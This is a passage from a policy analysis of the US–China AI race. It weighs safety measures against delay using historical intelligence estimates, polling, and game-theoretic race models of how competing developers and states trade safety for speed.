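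If each side's chance of being first stays the same, the own-origin share is the largest share of its catastrophe risk that a country can remove by making its own developers safer. When that share is 73%, perfectly safe American systems would still leave Americans with a 3% risk from China. If r_r were 0.40, that remaining risk would be 8%.

Real measures achieve much less, and delay reduces their effect. The table shows the effect of the example measure, which lowers r_o from 0.10 to 0.08, under different estimates of Chinese risk. It counts only the loss from catastrophe, not the loss from Chinese dominance.

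| Risk if China is first (r_r) | Own-origin share | Total catastrophe risk | Cut in total risk if the measure causes no delay | Cut if it raises China's chance of being first by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 9% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.15 | 73% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 16% | 10% | 4% |

The evidence on safety practices fits the third row better than the fourth. In the third row, the delay hardly matters, and the measure still cuts the total risk by about an eighth. In the fourth, the delay cancels more than half of the benefit, so Washington would have a strong reason to look for safety measures that cause no delay. The delay would outweigh the safety gain, raising the total chance of catastrophe, only if r_r were above about 0.61, six times the American figure.

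An official in Beijing using the numbers of the main example would get an own-origin share of 27%. Perfectly safe Chinese systems would remove only 3 of the 11 percentage points of risk that Chinese citizens face, because the other 8 come from American developers. China therefore has less to gain than the United States from making its own developers more careful, and would gain more if American developers became more careful. The Tribune reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

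## Errors and interests in judging the rival

American officials cannot see inside Chinese AI companies, so they rely on estimates of China's progress, and many of the people making those estimates have something to gain from the answer. Errors in these estimates matter because an official's belief about the lead determines both q and Δq.

The table shows the effect on one safety measure, which cuts the risk from American systems by two percentage points and uses up a month of the lead. It keeps the earlier bell curve and a sharp finish line, and changes only the lead that the official expects when advanced AI arrives.

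| Expected US lead | Chance that China is first (q) | Rise from one month's delay (Δq) | The measure passes if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40% | 0.047 | 0.21 |
| 7 months | 20% | 0.035 | 0.45 |
| 13 months | 6% | 0.015 | 1.35 |

An official with a loss ratio of 0.3 would approve the measure if the lead were seven months and refuse it if the lead were two, so underestimating a seven-month lead by five months would reverse the decision.

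### Past estimates of a rival's weapons

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the small programme that continued never produced a working reactor. The Allies found strong evidence of this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American project because its original purpose was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

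The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was a less excusable mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the United States was becoming vulnerable, and John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 campaign. The table compares American intelligence estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs with the actual number.

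| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Forecast in August 1958 for 1960 | 100 |
| Forecast in August 1958 for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Air Force estimate, June 1961 | At least 120 |
| Army and Navy estimate, June 1961 | No more than a few |
| Joint estimate, September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

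The United States already had several dozen long-range missiles. Early forecasts had relied heavily on the capacity of Soviet factories because analysts had little evidence of actual production. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The highest estimate came from the Air Force, which would get much of the money for new American missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds, so they had an interest in a low estimate, but theirs was nearly right.

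American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. In the 1970s critics accused the CIA of habitually underestimating Soviet forces, but the outside experts brought in to check its work overestimated several of them.

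These cases are famous because the estimates were so wrong, so we can't use them to judge how often such estimates fail. But they suggest where to look for errors about China. Researchers can download and test most leading Chinese models, so they have far better evidence than anyone had about Soviet missiles in 1958. They know much less about unreleased models, military use and theft, and theft helped the Soviet Union build its bomb earlier than expected.

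### The beliefs behind "but China"

Many Americans treat China's resources as if they were AI capabilities, according to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI policy. She describes a "but China" bundle of beliefs that people use to oppose regulation. Some concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data). Others concern what happens after a model is built, including the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She asks whether a Chinese advantage in the inputs would matter during a deliberate American slowdown.

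Qian's strongest argument is about electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips, as Qian accepts, but an American slowdown would not by itself give China more advanced chips.

Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 still did. Pay at leading Chinese companies is about an eighth of the American level, and scarce computing power limits what their researchers can try. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it leaves out researchers who never went to the United States, and DeepSeek is known for hiring people trained in China. Qian counts it as a weakness that DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at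 the end of 2025. A defender of caution could reply that such a small company should worry Americans more if it is only months behind.

Chinese and American developers begin training on much the same internet, despite China's supposed advantage in data from surveillance and from platforms that outsiders cannot search. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. More of the progress now comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model with specialised tasks and feedback. Qian quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% in late 2026. China's industry for making post-training data is at an early stage. This is a real disadvantage today, but China could reduce it during a slowdown of a year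 or two.

The worry about open models has more support. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists four families of Chinese models among the most capable open-weight ones and warns that the United States could cede this market to China. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Both may be right, but for American citizens the loss would be mostly market share, which adds very little to d. Chinese models would also stay cheap and open even if American companies did not slow down.

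Diffusion is harder to dismiss, because a country could gain military or industrial power by using slightly worse models more widely. Several Chinese robot makers have passed 1,000 units, though that is still very few for an economy of China's size. According to an analysis published by the Harvard Kennedy School, they could plausibly repeat China's success with electric cars and solar panels, but this depends heavily on how far Beijing mobilises the country behind them.

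Observers can easily mistake plans and speeches for achievements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI, and some observers concluded that China would release its models whatever the risk. Tech Policy Press points out that the second of the four views he presented in that speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

One argument for caution is that the main danger lies in surprises, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model, which startled Americans in January 2025. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* relays two forecasts of when China would match Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. A co-founder of Z.ai, a company with models to sell, expected a match by the end of 2026. The think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, which would put China ten months behind, a longer lag than the recent average.

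The defender might add that underestimating China could be irreversible, but so could underestimating the risk of a catastrophe. An official who uses a pessimistic guess for q and a middling guess for r_o has already biased the calculation against safety.

Qian also claims that no lead would ever be judged large enough, because the fear of losing is psychological and better benchmark results will not remove it. Her evidence for this is thinner, consisting of conversations in Washington and an inference from current policies. Wanting the biggest possible lead is also reasonable, because every extra month lowers q. But refusing a delay at every lead would be inconsistent, since in the table above a month's delay adds only a third as much to China's chances when the lead is 13 months as when it is two. Officials who say "get ahead first" should therefore be able to name a lead at which they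 would accept some delay, and it would be worth asking them to name it before the next test results come in.

### Who gains from the claim of falling behind

AI developers can use fear of China to argue against safety rules and for cheap power and government contracts. The same fear supports export controls, which hold back their Chinese competitors. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit". Chip sellers want access to the Chinese market, so they gain if Washington believes China will catch up even without American chips. In November 2025 the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Defence and intelligence agencies can ask for larger budgets when a rival looks dangerous.

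Politicians can use either a large or a small estimate of the US lead over China to argue for staying ahead. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States should keep its lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country must not lose the "AI arms race".

Chinese statements need the same scepticism. DT Next's *Risk and reward* notes that a country with weaker models has an obvious reason to give them away and play down the dangers, since doing so cuts into American profits. Advocates of a slowdown have their own interest in portraying China as far behind, because their proposals then look less risky.

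A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false. Amodei profits from export controls, but access to American chips may still be China's main constraint. The interest does affect how much we learn from hearing the claim. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is about to overtake the United States, and an agency would warn of this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If the agency gave false alarms just 10% of the time, the same warning should raise it to 69%. Evidence that others can check, such as a test result or a satellite photograph, should count for much more than either warning.

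### Whether talk of a race can create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. When leaders describe AI as a contest for supremacy, they give other countries reason to feel threatened and speed up, and they make shared risks harder to discuss. The race that follows encourages developers to neglect safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that researchers talk about AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

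Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West rests partly on misunderstanding, and that countries can agree on practical safety rules without sharing the same values. He made both arguments in a 2020 paper with colleagues including Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who now opposes uncontrolled superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he questions the evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence, and warns that Americans who assume it is may bring such a race about. Some Chinese companies, including Z.ai, do have superintelligence as a goal, so his argument is stronger about the state than about Chinese developers.

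These assumptions reach the people building AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the host recalls a Berkeley conference where people in many policy discussions, some of which included technical staff from leading AI companies, took it for granted that China would never slow down. If Chinese developers assume the same about Americans, both sides could race because of beliefs that neither has tested.

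Mistaken American fears of a missile gap may have contributed to a Soviet buildup. The Kennedy administration still deployed missiles on a huge scale after learning that the gap did not exist, and the force grew to 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and passed the United States in ICBMs around 1970. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet expansion was a reaction to the American programme, since Moscow had other reasons to build.

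The same doubt applies to AI. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it would compete for advanced chips and profits even if American politicians used gentler language. But q depends partly on how each side responds to the other, so an official who exaggerates the Chinese threat may help to make it real.

### What Americans choose between safety and speed

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and faster development. Gallup's 2025 question did not name China as the rival. A question by the polling firm Change Research, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), did name China, as did one described in Politico's *Poll* (2026).

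| Poll | Who answered | What choosing safety would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | AI develops more slowly | 80% chose safety rules, 9% speed |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | The lead in AI may pass to China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters outside the MAGA movement | China develops AI faster | 54% chose safety |
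| Politico, May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | China develops AI faster | 42% chose safety, 42% speed |

The alternative in the Politico question was to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump's most committed supporters split evenly, which suggests that naming China has some effect. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, measured that effect more directly. Support for the fastest possible development rose 14 points to 33% after a prompt about China, while 50% still wanted limits.

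Survey questions that don't mention losing some of the US lead in AI get more lopsided answers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation. This is useful evidence about whether Americans want rules, but it doesn't show how much of the lead they would give up for them.

In the Gallup poll, 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down, but most also think the country must develop it faster than China.

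Americans seem to care less about staying ahead in AI than about keeping it under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying so.

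These answers don't give a value for d. Someone who chooses safety may think Chinese dominance would be fairly mild, or may dread it but expect safety rules to make little difference to the race. Others may believe the United States has no lead left to lose. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although model tests show the United States ahead.

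To estimate d, a pollster would have to put numbers in the question. For example, the pollster could ask people whether they would accept a rule that cuts the risk of an American-made catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raises China's chance of being first from 20% to 23%. Varying the increase in China's chance would show where each person changes their mind. The result would be rough, because many people handle small probabilities badly, but it would measure the trade-off the government faces.

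In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% of the Republican voters surveyed said the government should be able to delay a new AI system if security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat.

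## Race models in which competitors choose how much safety to buy

Race models are game-theoretic models in which competitors trade safety against the chance of finishing first. Each side chooses its own level of risk in light of what the other may do, so a policy that makes safety easier may also change how much safety they want. The cost-benefit test for a safety measure leaves out this response, because it treats the risk from American systems, r_o, as a figure that policy can lower by a known amount. A poll question about safety and speed makes a similar simplification when it asks Americans what their own country should do as though China's behaviour were fixed.

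### The original model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and the race goes like this:

1. Each team gets a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
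4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The parameter e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters. If µ is 0.5, dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. If µ is 4, reducing precautions rarely changes the winner.

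Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With n teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x ÷ (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team |

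The last formula is the easiest to derive. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must choose a level at least Δ lower, and it would then get s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) · s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile when s is Δ ÷ e or less, so the leader chooses a safety level no higher than that.

If two teams compete with µ and e both at 0.5 and neither knows its capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, the more capable team wins, and its capability averages 0.33. Dividing by 1.5 gives an average safety level of 0.22 and a risk of 78%. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them averages 0.17, which gives an average safety level of 0.33 and a risk of 67%.

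| Change from the example | Nothing known | Own capability known | Everything known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages depend so heavily on µ, which nobody has measured, that they are useless as forecasts. The direction of each effect is more informative. Enmity raises the risk because it increases what a team gains by overtaking. Extra teams usually raise it because each team is less likely to win, so its own precautions protect it less often, while skimping on safety improves its chances as much as before. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. At a µ of 4, the risk is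 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own capability, because no team then has reason to feel desperate. Once teams know their own strength, weak ones take more risks to have a chance of winning. Strong teams give up part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. A small cut in safety then overtakes more rivals, so even the strong teams end up less careful. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, in which precautions could cost the leader its lead.

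### Enmity is the loss ratio

In this model, a team loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if a rival succeeds, compared with succeeding itself. This makes e the same quantity as the loss ratio, d, which the cost-benefit test uses to decide whether a government should accept a delay. Here it is used to predict how much risk competitors will take, which depends on whose estimate of the ratio they act on.

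Suppose citizens consider a rival's safe victory 0.3 times as bad as a disaster (d = 0.3). Two governments compete without knowing their own or each other's capabilities, and the relative importance of capability, µ, is 0.5. If both governments act on the citizens' figure, the risk of disaster is 17% and the citizens' expected loss is 0.29. If both act as though the figure were 0.6 (e = 0.6), because officials dread losing more than citizens do, the risk is 58% and the citizens' expected loss is 0.65. If both chose total safety, the expected loss would be 0.15. Each country wins half the time in all three cases, so neither gains anything when both reduce safety.

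Armstrong and colleagues cap e at 1. They acknowledge that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave such teams out. The cap matters little for a national count, since a d above 1 is hard to defend as an average. But it excludes a leader who sincerely believes "better dead than Red". Such a leader would be willing to forgo all precautions to win, because they would prefer even certain disaster to losing.

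### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their two states choose safety levels as before, but a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)]

The new parameter, m, measures the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 95% if m is 30. A high m therefore resembles a sharp finish line. If two states start out equal and one raises its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning falls by about 2 percentage points when m is 1 and about 15 when m is 6. This drop is the model's version of Δq.

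More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness helps. In the main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making both states' capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks, and close rivals gain less by skimping on safety. As in the original model, a race in which states don't know their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

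Better public estimates of China's lag could make both countries more careful in a gradual contest but more reckless in a close race with a decisive finish. This assumes both states know and agree on m. If one of them believes the race is more decisive than it is, both may cut corners on safety needlessly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built soon, and work sped up in secret. The case fits the model, but it could also be explained in several other ways, including by the outbreak of war. In *information in risky technology races*, a short summary of their paper, they caution against relying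 too much on any single model, including their own.

The basic version of the model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states choose less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A state also chooses less safety when its rival cares less about disasters. The researchers expect autocracies to care less than democracies, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

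### When safer technology gets used sooner

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that can also wait until they understand a technology better. They gain knowledge by chance over three stages, and at the third the technology is free of risk. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, so e is again the loss ratio.

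The main result is that a safety improvement can raise the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version of its AI carries a 21% chance of disaster, each state waits, and if the follower catches up, both use only the weaker version. If a safety breakthrough cuts the 21% to 16%, both use their most powerful version immediately. The breakthrough therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements reduce the risk, because both states are already using their most powerful version and cannot become less cautious.

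With enmity at 0.6, states choose the most dangerous option over a wider range of risks, so safety improvements are more likely to help. Safety improvements can therefore backfire when competitors are holding back a powerful system because they fear it, but would only make developers safer if they already deploy their best system.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower waits and the risk is lower than in a tie. If enmity is high and the follower's technology gives it a real chance of winning, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make Chinese developers give up or make them reckless, depending on how much China fears losing and what it can do with models a few months old.

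These results depend on the assumption that waiting makes the technology safer. A version of the model without a perfectly safe third stage gives similar results, but it still assumes that states learn over time to make a given level of capability safer. The examples also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, which real rivals may fail to find.

### Making computing power more expensive

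Governments can tax or subsidise the computing power that AI developers need. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when a higher price makes a race safer. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 is an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

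For identical developers, raising the price of compute increases safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling compute lowers the odds by 16%, so cheaper compute reduces safety. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling compute raises the odds by 19%, so a tax on compute would reduce safety.

A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as we like, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to a somewhat more cautious developer, because its competitors may sacrifice safety to keep up. A government that helps its own industry, but not enough to end the race, could therefore make disaster more likely.

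The result about large subsidies depends on the assumption that developers want performance only to win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a company that also profits from better models might spend cheap compute on improving them instead of on safety. They checked their claims numerically at many points but did not prove them. Experiments support the formula for performance well, but there is much less evidence that safety follows a similar formula, and nobody knows the value of θ for catastrophic risks.

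The players get 1 for winning, 0 for losing and −D for a disaster. On the scale used here, the loss ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + D). If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, D is 1 and the ratio is 0.5.

### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts pointed out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that the original model does not show how teams learn from one another or respond to incentives. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate 100 teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe team pays for precautions. An unsafe team skips them and works v times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

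In a short race for a large prize, two thresholds matter. The teams do better overall if everyone is safe when

p > 1 − 1/v

but they learn to be safe only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe team takes all of it against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, while a safe team gets half against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, regulation makes teams worse off because they gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the risk. Between the thresholds, regulation helps because teams choose to be unsafe although all would gain from safety. Above 78%, teams choose safety without regulation.

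A national cost-benefit analysis cannot use the 33% figure. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the unsafe team and takes away no more than its winnings. Han and colleagues report the same pattern when competitors share the setback, but they still measure success by the teams' average earnings. A catastrophe that kills most citizens is far worse than losing a prize, so regulation would be worthwhile at much lower risks. The analysis can still use the gap between the thresholds, a range in which competitors will not become safe by themselves.

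The type of penalty also matters. A team caught being unsafe loses only that round's earnings, which are trivial compared with the final prize, so the chance of being caught appears in neither threshold. In a long race, where most income comes along the way, monitoring does work and safe behaviour spreads more easily. Han and colleagues also find cases in long races where teams are too cautious and a government should encourage risk. According to Jensen and colleagues, later work by Han's group found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that taxes, unlike subsidies, can hold back innovation too much.

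### How much of a safety budget competition can absorb

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, notes that seat belts and bicycle helmets lose some, but not all, of their benefit this way. Competition between AI developers could remove the whole benefit of added safety, because each developer can trade it for performance.

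A small addition to the Armstrong model shows when competitors would respond to free safety by cutting their own precautions. In the two-team example with no information, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk. If researchers give every team 0.2 of safety for free, each team cuts its own precautions to 0.3 and the risk stays the same. If the free amount is 0.7, the teams drop all their own precautions, but the safety level still rises to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. If researchers instead halve how much each unit of safety slows a team down, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Reducing the slowdown from further safety can therefore be very effective, even where a modest amount of free safety may have no effect.

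Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that the size of a safety improvement matters. Small improvements may not reduce risk until developers are already pushing performance as far as is practical, after which any improvement reduces it. The group considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, since its model produces one only under quite restrictive assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a different model, but its finding that safety improvements can increase risk also depends on special conditions. It seems more reasonable to expect that part of the safety benefit will be lost, though nobody has measured this loss for AI.

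When developers give up some safety to go faster, their country still gets some benefit, because speed lowers the chance that the rival is first. In the running example, a measure that causes no delay cuts the risk from American systems by two percentage points. Suppose that developers give up half of this reduction to go faster, which lowers China's chance of being first by one point. Chinese developers might then learn the same methods and make the same trade, which would restore China's chance of being first and cut the risk from Chinese systems by one point.

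| What happens to the added safety | Gain if d is 0.3 | Gain if d is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| American developers keep it all | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| They spend half on speed | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Chinese developers do the same | 0.009 | 0.008 |

An official with a d of 1 would slightly prefer that American developers use half the gain to move faster, but about half the benefit disappears once China does the same.

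Low-cost safety measures can still be worth funding when competitors respond to them by moving faster. If that response offset three-quarters of every safety gain, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would have to cut risk by about 1 in 16,000 before the offset to justify its cost, instead of 1 in 65,000, which is still a small reduction. The case for Jones's much larger budget is more sensitive to the offset. In his baseline, the first dollar is worth three times its cost, so if competition absorbed more than two-thirds of the effect, optimal spending would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

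## Race models in which states choose to race or pause

Governments must decide whether to race at all, as well as how much to invest in safety. Recent models differ on whether a worse potential AI catastrophe gives a self-interested state more reason to hold back. Depending on the model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe restrains states only if each thinks the other may hold back, restrains them even against a rival that is racing, or does not restrain them at all.

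### When the cost of catastrophe drops out

In a report for the think tank RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries trying to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from managing risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of the countries will succeed in building AGI.

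The country that builds it first gets A. The other gets B, the benefit of using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country's expected payoffs are:

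| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The payoffs become:

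| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 70 | 58 − c |
| Country accelerates | 82 − c | 70 − c |

The threshold is c = 12. Below it, each country does better by accelerating whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 5, for example, each gets 65 when both accelerate but would get 70 if both held back. Above 12, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

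In the right-hand column, c appears in both cells, so it doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. A country whose rival is certain to accelerate gains 12 by accelerating too. The rival has already created the danger, so the country can affect only its own chance of being first.

A government is rarely certain what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability g, holding back is the better choice when g is greater than 12 ÷ c. Abraham and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their payoffs. With c at 15, the government must be more than 80% confident that its rival will hold back. This threshold falls to 50% when c is 24 and to 10% when c is 120. The prospect of a worse catastrophe can therefore lead states to hold back, because they need less confidence that their rivals will do the same.

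Both countries have to be worried, though. If c is 30 for the United States but only 5 for China, China accelerates whatever the United States does, and the United States does best to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they acknowledge that different perceptions could change the result.

### What changes when countries choose again and again

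Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody builds AGI, in which case both countries collect a return on the ordinary AI they have developed so far. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R

Here R is how much more a country earns per round by staying at baseline than by accelerating, when its rival stays at baseline. R could be positive if careful development produced more reliable products, but it seems more likely to be negative, because a country that accelerates has better models to sell. If p is 0.9 and accelerating earns 1 extra per round, the threshold for c rises from 12 to 21. Ordinary commercial profits can therefore make restraint harder, even when AGI is probably many rounds away.

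Restraint is easier if each country can respond to what the other does. In a strategy called a grim trigger, both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If we ignore the returns on ordinary AI, c then has to exceed only 12 × (1 − p) for restraint to hold. With p at 0.9, the threshold is 1.2 instead of 12, because a country that cheats has only a 10% chance of seeing AGI arrive before its rival reacts. After that, it faces the full risk of a race without a head start. The threat is believable because accelerating is the best response to a rival that has accelerated.

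This works only if countries can detect cheating, and it works less well as AGI gets closer. When p falls to 0.3, the threshold rises back to 8.4. The model keeps p constant, but in a real race p would presumably fall, so an agreement that was easy to keep at first might break down near the end.

### A pause that can survive a racing rival

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often argue that no state would keep to one. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, had announced the plan about a month before a public statement called for a ban in October 2025. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors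 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October statement.

In the model, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause, and only the winner's choice affects the risk of catastrophe. If the winner raced, the safety level s is 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the winner paused, s is 1 and there is no risk.

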